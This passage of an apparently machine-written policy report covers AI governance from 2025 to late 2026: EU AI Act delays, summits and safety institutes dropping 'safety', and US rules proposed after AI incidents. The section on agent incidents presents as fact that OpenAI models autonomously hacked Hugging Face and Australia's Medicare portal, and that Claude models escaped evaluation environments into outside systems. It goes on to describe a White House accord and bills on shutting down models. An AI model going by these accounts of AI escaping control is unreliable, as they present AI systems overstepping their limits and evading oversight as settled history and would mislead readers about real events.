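| High-risk uses such as hiring, education, credit and policing | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into products | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Ban on AI systems for sexual images of people without consent, and for child sexual abuse material | None | December 2026 |

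*Artificial Intelligence*, a Council press release carried by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives the new dates for high-risk systems. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment, education and credit assessment among the postponed uses. ComplexDiscovery pointed out that the AI Office's enforcement date had not changed. As of December 2026, the AI Office can act against a frontier developer that neglects the risk of cyberattacks, but a vendor of biased hiring software has another year before its duties under the Act begin. Older laws on discrimination and data protection still apply to the vendor's customers.

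Lawmakers explained the delay mainly by saying that the technical standards and the national bodies that would oversee compliance were late, which made the rules more burdensome than expected. The Commission had wanted the rules to start once it confirmed that the standards were ready, with a final deadline after that. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Lawmakers also weakened companies' duty to ensure that staff understand AI, and now require only measures to support that understanding.

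The frontier rules didn't have this problem, because the code of practice, though about two months late, came out before the duties for general-purpose models began. It had to suit only a few companies that already had safety frameworks, whereas the standards had to work for everything from lifts to school admissions.

The delay also covered AI in lifts and medical devices, where safety means preventing physical injury, so it did not favour safety in general over rights. Within months, lawmakers banned systems that produce AI-generated sexual images, a present harm that they described as a danger to both safety and fundamental rights. Only the rules for frontier models kept their dates and duties largely unchanged.

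### Why the frontier rules fared better

California passed frontier safety rules alongside other AI laws, including one that helped drivers to organise, while its general bills on automated decisions stalled. The EU kept its frontier safety rules on schedule but delayed its high-risk rules. Neither government repealed worker or anti-discrimination protections to make room for the frontier safety rules.

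The number of businesses affected explains part of this. SB 53's main duties apply to only a handful of companies, and nine organisations had registered opposition or asked for amendments by the time of the committee's analysis. SB 7 would have applied to any employer using the software, and AB 1018 had more than 70 opponents. The EU's high-risk rules also apply to far more businesses than its rules for frontier models do.

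Covering few companies can't be the whole explanation for why a bill became law, because SB 1047 covered few companies and still failed. SB 53 required a few companies to do what most of them said they were already doing. The signed chatbot law was also milder than the vetoed one, so light duties helped a bill survive whether or not it dealt with catastrophe.

Both governments were also wary of new burdens on business in areas far from AI. EEAS describes the AI changes as part of a "simplification" drive that had produced ten packages, including ones on agriculture and chemicals. In the same month that he rejected SB 7, Newsom vetoed a bill to help collect unpaid wages and another about port truckers whom companies wrongly treat as self-employed. He did so partly because of the costs or work the bills would involve. He wasn't opposed to labour rules in general, since he signed a law against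 contracts that leave workers in debt if they quit early.

SB 1047 suggests that concern about catastrophe does not naturally lead to disclosure rules. Supporters who were worried about catastrophe wrote a bill with audits, a regulator and a ban on releasing dangerous models, and the legislature passed it. Disclosure rules replaced those measures after Newsom vetoed the bill, and the business lobby's objections further weakened the replacement, SB 53. The labour movement did not treat frontier safety as a rival cause. The union federation that sponsored SB 7 also supported SB 53, while the chamber of commerce opposed SB 7 and tried to soften SB 53.

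## Summits and institutes drop the word safety, February 2025 to July 2026

From February 2025, governments stopped framing their AI summits around safety. By the end of the year, they had also removed the word from the names of the British and American institutes and of the network that connects them. This is a natural test of the claim that the safety frame crowds out other concerns. If the claim is true, rights, work and the concentration of power should have received more attention as governments dropped the word.

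The test is imperfect because politics changed at the same time. Donald Trump returned to the US presidency in January 2025 and, as one of his first acts, rescinded President Biden's 2023 executive order (Meyer, 2025, *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*). The order had covered workers and civil rights as well as safety, so rescinding it removed those provisions too. A government that dislikes regulation may abandon safety rules and labour protections together, which could explain why rights and labour failed to gain, if they did. Gains would be stronger evidence because they would have come in a less favourable political climate.

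### The Paris AI Action Summit

France and India co-chaired the third summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025 as the AI Action Summit. According to a University of Arizona summary, President Emmanuel Macron wanted an optimistic meeting about innovation, investment, environmental sustainability and access to AI. Companies were a small minority in the group that prepared the governance discussion. Its co-chairs, Singh and Verdier, reported in their *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* that 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations had met for seven months.

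The summit's final statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published in full, has six priorities:

- wider access to AI, to reduce digital divides
- AI that is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy
- conditions in which innovation can thrive without market concentration
- good effects on work and labour markets
- sustainability "for people and the planet"
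- better coordination of international governance.

The signatories wanted a network of observatories to study how AI affects jobs, and hoped to use AI to improve working conditions and "social dialogue" (talks between employers, unions and governments). They called for AI based on human rights and said governance should cover subjects including gender equality, consumer protection and intellectual property. Some also launched a platform to fund and support AI in the public interest.

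At Bletchley, governments had promised nothing on working conditions or market power. In Paris they discussed both, as one would expect if the safety frame had been keeping those subjects out. The promises were weak, though. An observatory might eventually count the caseworker jobs that the benefits office cut when it bought a language model, but the caseworkers would still have had no say in the purchase.

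The new subjects also took room from safety. The signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments that companies had made there, but added no new promise on severe risks. A summit can hold only so many sessions and produce only so much text, so subjects probably compete for room on its agenda, even if people's concern about one doesn't reduce their concern about another.

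Fifty-eight countries signed, including China and India, along with the European Union and the African Union Commission. The United States and Britain refused.

US Vice-President JD Vance set out the American position in a speech on the second day, saying he would talk about "AI opportunity" rather than safety, which had been in the title of an earlier summit. He told the other leaders that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future, according to *The Spectator*'s transcript, *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*. He also warned that "excessive regulation" could cripple the industry, which the Los Angeles Times (2025) described as a rebuke to Europe. *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit*, by the law firm Mintz (2025), lists his four priorities as keeping American AI the world's best, avoiding excessive regulation, removing ideological bias from AI, and pursuing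 a "pro-worker growth path".

Two of these priorities resemble the critics' concerns, but Vance meant something different by them. He wanted to remove ideological bias, whereas critics of hiring software worry about women and minorities losing out on jobs. He also presented workers' interests as part of growth, in a speech that opposed new rules on companies building AI.

Meyer reports that many observers thought the statement's language on inclusion and digital divides had guaranteed an American refusal, given the Trump administration's hostility to diversity programmes. Britain's government complained instead that the statement offered too little "practical clarity" on global governance and left "harder questions" about national security unanswered. The United States objected to the prospect of more regulation, and neither country complained that the statement had neglected rights or work.

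### Britain's AI Security Institute

Three days after Vance's speech, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. When Rishi Sunak set up the institute in 2023, he said it would explore every kind of risk, "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme. The institute's first plan listed bias and discrimination among the societal effects it would evaluate.

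Kyle (2025) set out the new remit in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science and technology committee. The institute would focus on serious risks "with security implications", and a new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry. Kyle also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not their developers had released them openly.

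The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle wrote that his department was dealing with them elsewhere, through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports "socio-technical solutions" to discrimination, and through its work on AI assurance, meaning ways to check that organisations adopt AI responsibly. His letter, ten days after the announcement, showed that the institute was still focusing on loss of control, though Meyer had thought on the day of the announcement that it had stopped. Kyle cited Yoshua Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* and warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them.

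Ministers said that little had changed. In a written statement, *AI Security Institute* (UK Parliament, 2025), Kyle said that the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". A spokesperson for his department told UKTN that bias and freedom of speech had "never been priorities for the Institute" (*AI Safety Institute rebrand is a 'downgrade' of ethics standards*).

The record contradicts the stronger version of this claim. According to Meyer, the institute had studied whether AI could manipulate public opinion and what might happen if biased systems helped to run transport or emergency services. It had also invited grant applications on these subjects. A weaker version is plausible, because the institute's joint tests with its American counterpart in late 2024 covered weapons, hacking and software engineering. The government denied that it was removing anything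 when it removed bias from the institute's work, of which bias seems to have been a real but secondary part.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, made one of the main objections. He told The Independent, in *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, that a whole range of harms might now go unaddressed. He pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and feared that ignoring such risks would turn the public against the technology. He was unsure who would deal with them if the government agency did not.

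Kyle's letter partly answered Birtwistle by naming two programmes. But helping companies build fairer tools is different from testing the most capable models for bias, and Kyle did not say that either programme would do such testing.

Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact objected for another reason. He argued that if the government stopped asking what data companies used to train their models, it would leave decisions about that data to the most powerful internet platforms instead of exploring them "in the democratic light of day". Moving the work to another part of the same department would address his objection only if officials there asked the same questions.

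If a gang used AI to submit thousands of false claims to the benefits office, the institute's criminal misuse team would have good reason to take an interest. The case of the 100 households that lost their rent money because nobody telephoned them would fall outside the institute's new remit, because no criminal was involved.

At the same time, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using the company's assistant, Claude, in public services. Ministers also planned to use Anthropic's Economic Index, which infers how people use AI at work from anonymised conversations with Claude, to adapt Britain's "workforce and innovation strategies". The index may well be useful, but the government would be relying partly on an AI company's own data to judge how AI was affecting jobs. Kyle said the changes would help to "unleash AI and grow the economy", which Meyer heard as an echo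 of Vance.

### The American institute and the international network

On 3 June 2025, the US government renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* described the renamed center as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (Broadband Breakfast, 2025) reported that Lutnick wanted its evaluations to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The center would also investigate "malign foreign influence" through rival countries' AI systems.

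The word "demonstrable" seems meant to exclude more speculative dangers, such as loss of control. The rest of the list is close to what the old institute had been testing for. Carvao (2025) described the change as a move from safety to "secure innovation", and found it somewhat contradictory that Lutnick promised both to meet national security standards and to keep such standards from limiting innovators.

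The centre remained part of the standards agency NIST. In a presentation that month, NIST (2025) described it as industry's "primary point of contact" in the US government for testing commercial AI systems. An agency that depends on companies for access to their models needs an arrangement like this, as the old institute did. But the description includes no equivalent contact point for workers or the public.

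Testing expanded under the new name. The old institute had signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, and in May 2026 the centre announced others with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order whose title paired "innovation" with "security". It let developers voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before release. The order ruled out any mandatory licence, put the Treasury and two security agencies in charge, and left NIST only a consultative role. Tanner and colleagues note that the order does not directly mention testing, and that it was unclear whether the access scheme would connect with the centre's evaluations. Three days later, in a memorandum on national security, Trump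 told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limited how the government could use their products.

American policy still addressed rights. In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to adopt AI "while maintaining strong safeguards for civil rights, civil liberties, and privacy" (quoted in *Sovereignty, safety, and scale*, Brookings, 2026). That guidance covers only the government's own use of AI, so it would apply to a federal benefits office but not to a retail chain's hiring software.

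At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It kept the same ten members, with Britain as coordinator. In *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the UK government linked the network's work to public trust, which it called vital to AI adoption and so to new jobs and business opportunities.

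The new name fits the technical work that the members had already limited themselves to when they launched the network a year earlier. It is less informative than the old name in one way, because officials can measure an AI system for many purposes, and "safety" indicated which one they had in mind.

### The New Delhi declaration

India held the fourth summit, the AI Impact Summit, in February 2026. It was the first in a developing country, and the organisers opened it to some 300,000 people, compared with about 150 at Bletchley. Fortune (2026) reported that many participants hoped it would help middle-sized powers keep AI's benefits from going mainly to a few American and Chinese companies.

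Counts of the countries and organisations that endorsed the final declaration vary because some joined late. IANS (2026), in *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, reported 88 on 21 February and 91 three days later. The latest list, from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), has 92 entries: 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The United States, Britain, China and Russia all endorsed the declaration.

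The text has seven pillars, or "chakras": human capital, access for social empowerment, trustworthy AI, energy efficiency, science, the "democratizing" of AI resources, and economic growth and social good. The words "safety" and "rights" do not appear in it.

Under the heading "Secure and Trusted AI", the signatories call security, trustworthiness and robustness "foundational to building trust and maximizing societal and economic benefits". They recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policies that enable innovation. They also welcome a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and advice. They mention no particular danger from frontier or ordinary models.

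On work, they take note of voluntary principles for reskilling and a guide to developing the workforce. In Entman's terms, the problem is that people lack skills for an AI economy, and the remedy is to train them. The former caseworkers might get a training course. But training would not help the claimants who can no longer reach anyone by telephone, or give staff elsewhere a say before their employers buy similar software.

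Access to AI gets the most attention. The signatories want AI resources to be affordable enough for every country to develop and use the technology, and they note a voluntary Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI. Wider access partly addresses concentrated power, since a country that can run its own models depends less on foreign companies. But it addresses power between countries, not the power of an employer over staff or of a ministry over citizens.

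| | Bletchley, 2023 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 28 countries and the EU | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency |
| United States and Britain | Both signed | Neither signed | Both signed |
| Safety | Main subject, with a plan for cooperation on frontier risks | One aim among several | Security and trust, through voluntary measures |
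| Human rights | Recognised as important | Recognised as important | Not mentioned |
| Work | Only as an area where AI is used | Observatories, working conditions, social dialogue | Skills and retraining |
| Market concentration | Not mentioned | To be avoided | Not mentioned, but wider access to AI resources |

The table suggests that moving away from the safety framing did not steadily bring policy closer to the critics' concerns. Work and market concentration received more attention in Paris, but a year later the language on working conditions and human rights was gone.

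Amba Kak, co-director of the AI Now Institute, called the New Delhi declaration "another round of generic voluntary promises" in the AFP report *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (Khaleej Times, 2026). She thought the American signature revealed an industry-approved agenda that did not meaningfully protect the public.

The text supports the first part of this criticism, since it uses the word "voluntary" ten times. It is less clear why the United States signed. Michael Kratsios, the head of the US delegation, said at the summit that his government "totally" rejected global governance of AI, so it presumably signed because the declaration committed it to nothing. Brookings is more hopeful and sees the signature as a possible sign that Washington will accept cooperation as long as it is voluntary. India delayed publication by a day to attract as many signatories as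 possible. A text that the United States, China, Iran and the members of the EU could all endorse was likely to be vague, whichever word the organisers put in the title.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who campaigns on catastrophic risk, also found the declaration too weak, though he was milder than Kak, who works on present harms. Russell told AFP that the commitments were "not completely inconsequential" and that countries should build on them to make binding law.

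DFRLab (2026), a research group at the Atlantic Council, noted in *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* that the declaration contains no specific commitments on biased systems, misuse of surveillance, displacement of workers or enforceable safety standards. It also found that civil society and workers' organisations had only a weak presence at the summit. So the participation problem that the TUC had complained about before Bletchley continued after the summits dropped the safety framing. DFRLab did see merit in the attention to health, farming and education, as a corrective to debates dominated by existential risk or competition between companies.

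In one of the more practical commitments made outside the declaration, organisations and governments agreed to develop data and benchmarks for testing AI in under-represented languages and cultures, as the Global Government Forum reported in *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*. A model that handles English well may misunderstand someone who writes in Santali, and most existing tests would not detect this. The work is still model evaluation, but it serves people whom earlier tests largely left out.

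India expected more than $200 billion of investment over the next two years, and American technology companies announced several deals at the summit. Fortune called the week "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments".

### The UN dialogue in Geneva

The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The General Assembly had created it by consensus in August 2025, together with a scientific panel. Delegations from 163 countries took part, according to the United Nations' page on the *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* adds that more than 60 ministers and 1,000 other organisations attended.

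The panel published its preliminary report a few days earlier. Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa chair the panel, whose 40 members come from every region. Its seven domains include the economy, security, human rights and democracy, and child safety, as Xinhua (2026) reported in *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*. The panel thus took up the broader concerns that the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* had left to it.

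Tanner and colleagues highlight three of the panel's findings. The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15 per cent. The length of the software tasks that AI agents can complete is doubling every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling them lag behind. The panel also documented links between chatbots that flatter their users and severe damage to mental health. It thus reported on concentrated power, loss of control and a present harm together. Bengio warned that science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause "catastrophic harm".

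The panel made no policy recommendations, because its chairs thought recommending policies would politicise the evidence. That left governments to choose the remedies.

Before the meeting, the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Aneja and Gupta (2026), of the research organisation Digital Futures Lab, report in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that civil society sent the most submissions and that over half of the suggestions came from Asia and Africa. "Safety" probably had a broad meaning here, since the organisers' theme was "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI". Even so, the rankings are some evidence against the idea that only AI companies and a few rich countries want governments to put safety first.

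The meeting's two chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, produced a summary instead of an agreement. The UN Innovation Network, in *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, gives the four areas in which they saw views converging:

- AI holds promise for development, provided governments weigh it against the risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Large gaps remain between countries in computing power, data and skills.
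- Governments must consider human rights, and particularly the protection of children, at every stage of AI's development and use.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

Governments agreed less on human rights than this suggests. *Dialogue as Governance*, published on the international law blog EJIL: Talk! (2026), examined national statements. It found no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in the statement by the Group of 77 and China, which represents most developing countries, and no reference to human rights in those of Japan and Türkiye. The EU, Australia and Uruguay all referred to international human rights law. Omitting human rights from a short speech does not amount to opposing them, but the governments that did so evidently had other priorities. Access to AI was the recurring theme.

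Aneja and Gupta argue that delegates treated greater access to AI as desirable in itself, and so avoided asking who profits when a "brittle and risky technology" spreads, or whether it helps development at all. The panel and the delegates worried about the concentration of power but seldom named the companies or governments responsible. Delegates said little about AI in war or domestic surveillance, and the UN cannot enforce anything they agree on.

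This resembles Brian Chen's objection that "AI safety" leaves out the question of who owns the technology and who has power over whom. The Geneva meeting also left out much of that question, even though its agenda put opportunity and access ahead of safety and had a separate theme for human rights. That makes it harder to blame the omission on the word "safety".

Aneja and Gupta also criticise the absence of the United States. A White House adviser, Katie Strickland, did speak about adoption and economic growth, but no senior official led the US delegation as Harris had at Bletchley.

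### What filled the space

Growth and adoption gained the most prominence. At the G7 summit in Évian in June 2026, leaders held a working lunch with executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other companies, which Tanner and colleagues describe as unprecedented. That month the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement on an "AI Opportunity Partnership". A new UN-backed commission, AI for Good, brought together heads of state, UN officials and executives of companies such as Nvidia and Amazon. Companies' access to world leaders grew while summits were dropping the word "safety", which suggests that their influence did not come mainly from talk of safety.

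Officials in London and Washington went on testing whether models could help with weapons and cyberattacks, and gave intelligence and defence bodies a larger part in the work. The renamed institutes gave up or played down the other subjects that "safety" had covered. In Britain these were bias and other effects on society, which had a place in a technical institute under the broad meaning of "safety" but not under "security".

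Work received more attention in some places, but workers gained little more protection. Chueri and Törnberg found that parliaments discussed AI and jobs more often, but speakers mostly proposed investing in AI or adopting it. The EU postponed its rules for hiring software. The critics' strongest evidence is the Paris statement and the UN panel. The statement gave work and market concentration more attention when organisers widened the agenda, and the panel gave human rights and the economy separate domains, but neither came with binding duties.

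Politicians had largely stopped talking about AI safety, but they returned to the language of safety for some of the people AI already harms, mainly children. G7 leaders called for systems suited to a user's age and joint action against AI-generated images of child abuse, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, proposed an AI Child Safety Pledge.

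## AI agent incidents and the rules proposed after them, July to December 2026

Safety returned to the centre of AI policy in the second half of 2026, after AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into computer systems their developers had not meant them to reach. The Trump administration, which had removed the word "safety" from the name of its testing institute a year earlier, signed a safety agreement with six companies in September. Members of Congress went further and proposed licences, government inspectors and liability for damage, but none of their bills had become law by early December.

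### The break-ins and the warnings

OpenAI's models, acting on their own, hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other developers. The hack changed the politics more than any other incident. On 23 July two members of the House of Representatives proposed a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) presents the bill as a response to the hack.

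Other developers had similar trouble. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from the company's evaluation environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta also disclosed a testing incident. Agents from American laboratories reportedly attacked government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada as well (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). In the Australian case, an OpenAI agent breached a portal for data from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, in June, and the government did not hear of it until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely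 unacceptable".

Several of these break-ins began during model evaluation, the remedy that governments had favoured since Bletchley. To find out whether a model can hack, testers have to let it try, so they need a secure test environment as well as a good test. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the New York Times reported on 29 September that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. System safety engineers look for management causes like this one. Measuring the models' abilities more accurately would not have made executives listen to their staff or cut the test environment off from the internet.

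Warnings from inside the industry added to the pressure. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a statement called Pacing the Frontier. According to Rep. Whitesides, one of the legislators who took up the idea, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow automated AI research. In September the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, citing AI companies' failure to "act responsibly". According to Breese, Coxon feared that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. More researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic joined the calls for a slowdown, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier".

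At a panel in Washington on 11 September, the editor Justin Hendrix read out some of that fortnight's headlines, which he reproduces in *AI Governance Reaches Crisis Point Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit* (Hendrix, 2026). Besides the extinction warnings, they included reports that Iran had used Anthropic's model to target American warships and that the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, had used it to try to build ballistic missiles. According to one headline, Congress was "suddenly waking up to the AI doomsday threat".

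The break-ins involved both sides of the old argument between present harms and catastrophic risk. They had already harmed identifiable victims, and they were also small examples of the loss of control that safety researchers had predicted and many ethics researchers had thought negligible. They gave politicians a reason to act on frontier AI that did not depend on forecasts, but no new reason to act on hiring software.

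### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" here means roughly what everyone else calls AI. On the same day Trump ordered federal agencies to use the new term instead of the old one. The accord is about the frontier models that companies train and deploy now, and it asks each company for four layers of control:

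1. Staff monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including dangers involving cyberattacks, biology and chemicals. They also make sure that the model doesn't hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
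4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that problems get fixed.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

These duties cover more of how a company is run than the promises developers made at the White House in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024, which were mostly about testing models and publishing frameworks. An internal team reporting directly to the board, for example, might have got it to consider the warnings at OpenAI. The accord is less narrowly technical than the earlier promises, but it still treats safety as a matter of corporate management and gives government officials no role in any of its four layers. The outside auditor assesses whether the company's controls work, and the company decides whether the remaining risk is one that society should accept.

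The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) points out that the agreement also states no consequences for a company that ignores it. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* notes that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer protection agency.

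The signatories disagreed about how much they had settled. Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg both called the accord a start, while Trump's adviser David Sacks declared that companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety. The text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the administration's Super Intelligence Force, a task force Trump announced in October, has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. The deadline will at least show which companies have complied, but a company that chooses its own auditor still has a good deal of influence over how strict the audit is.

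The accord names a few severe harms, gives more authority to company boards and auditors, and leaves companies to police themselves. Of the measures that followed the incidents in Washington, only the accord took effect that autumn.

### What five companies want from government

Four of the signatories, along with Microsoft, have published fuller proposals for governing AI. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared them in November. Microsoft's proposal dates from 2023, and the others are recent.

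| | Release of new models | Audits and disclosure | State law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new agency tests models and can block one that poses a significant risk of catastrophe | Assessors assigned at random; extensive transparency; 15 days to report stolen models | Federal law may override it only if at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposal |
| OpenAI | The existing federal testing centre does more, with no position on whether it could halt a release | Independent audits, a public safety framework and incident reports | States lead on child safety, energy and education, and their laws form a bridge to a national standard |
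| Google | Developers certify themselves to a new body that industry funds and government supervises | Yearly audits by established firms, at first on whether a company followed its own process | No explicit position on overriding it |
| Microsoft | A new regulator licenses models and the data centres that train them | Outside testing as part of licensing; yearly transparency reports | Critical of the current patchwork of rules |
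| Meta | No review before release; government sees partly trained models instead | No mention of outside audits | Focuses on cooperation with the federal government |

The companies disagree most about whether anyone should be able to stop a release. Anthropic and Microsoft would give a government body that power. Google describes its scheme as certification, not a discretionary power to block releases. Meta opposes such a power, arguing that a delay of "even by a month" could lose the United States its lead. It would lend the government technical staff and let officials look at a model during training, so they would learn about its abilities early but have no say over its release.

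Their business interests probably explain some of this. Microsoft rents out computing power, and its plan would require cloud providers to know who their customers are, which suits large, established providers better than new ones. Under Google's plan, auditors would at first check only whether a company had followed its own process, so a developer with lax rules could pass by following them. Anthropic's proposal to assign auditors at random is the most serious attempt to address a familiar weakness of auditing, that auditors who want to be rehired have a reason to be lenient.

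Anthropic's position became less clear on 16 October, when Politico published a confidential draft bill that it had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the terms. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any such danger within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. AI companies could pay the evaluators, provided the payment didn't depend on the results. The bill would also override some state laws.

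Under these terms a regulator might have been unable to act on the break-ins of 2026. The damage from the Medicare breach was far below $1 billion. To block the model behind it, officials would have had to show that the breach made a far larger attack foreseeable and imminent, which is hard to do before one happens. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release, and that Anthropic's business interests had outweighed its safety concerns. Anthropic replied that the draft represented the framework it had been promoting since June and contained "sensible policies". The threshold is close to the one in California's SB 53. But SB 53's threshold determines what companies must plan for and report, whereas the draft's would limit when the government may step in.

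Meta opposes what Microsoft and Anthropic have asked for on the main question. The proposals therefore fit poorly with the view, often held by critics of the safety frame, that "industry" is a single interest that uses safety to shape the rules. The companies' choice of subjects fits that view better, because their positions are mostly about releases, audits, security and who regulates, although Pielemeier and colleagues found that OpenAI and Google consider a wider range of risks than the others. No proposal in the comparison would give workers or the public a part in these decisions. The comparison covers only three broad areas, so it suggests the companies' priorities but does not fully describe their views.

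### From the FRONTIER Act to the SAFE AI Act

Members of Congress wrote many bills between July and December 2026. In July, Reps. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026).

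On the same day, three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of a much longer draft published in June. Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines catastrophic risk much as SB 53 does. The bill applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, according to Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). All of them would have to produce transparency and incident reports. Those with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to register, publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly independent audit, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. A developer with $200 million in revenue and $2 billion in spending would have these additional duties but not SB 53's heaviest ones, which start at $500 million in revenue.

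In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Senator John Kennedy had another kill switch bill, Senator Josh Hawley had a safety bill, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence. Senators told reporters that none of these three proposals was moving (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). In the House, none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

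The three bills that were most developed by early December would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations for advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Sen. Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats) and Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
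| Who tests models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Condition for release | No binding federal safety standard, but the government can block a model | Approval in advance | Standards that the government sets, with a power to block |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |
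| Status on 4 December 2026 | Proposed; July version went to committee | Introduced on 3 December | Discussion draft |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the bills they compared. Government evaluators would test a model before the developer used it internally and again before release. The earlier test matters because several of the 2026 break-ins happened before any public release. Officials could also require companies to keep the growth in their models' abilities within set bounds and to maintain a specified level of human oversight, which would in effect let the government forbid fully automated AI research.

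Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) announced the plan on 19 November. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but the plan's main weakness is that most of its other measures would take 18 months to start.

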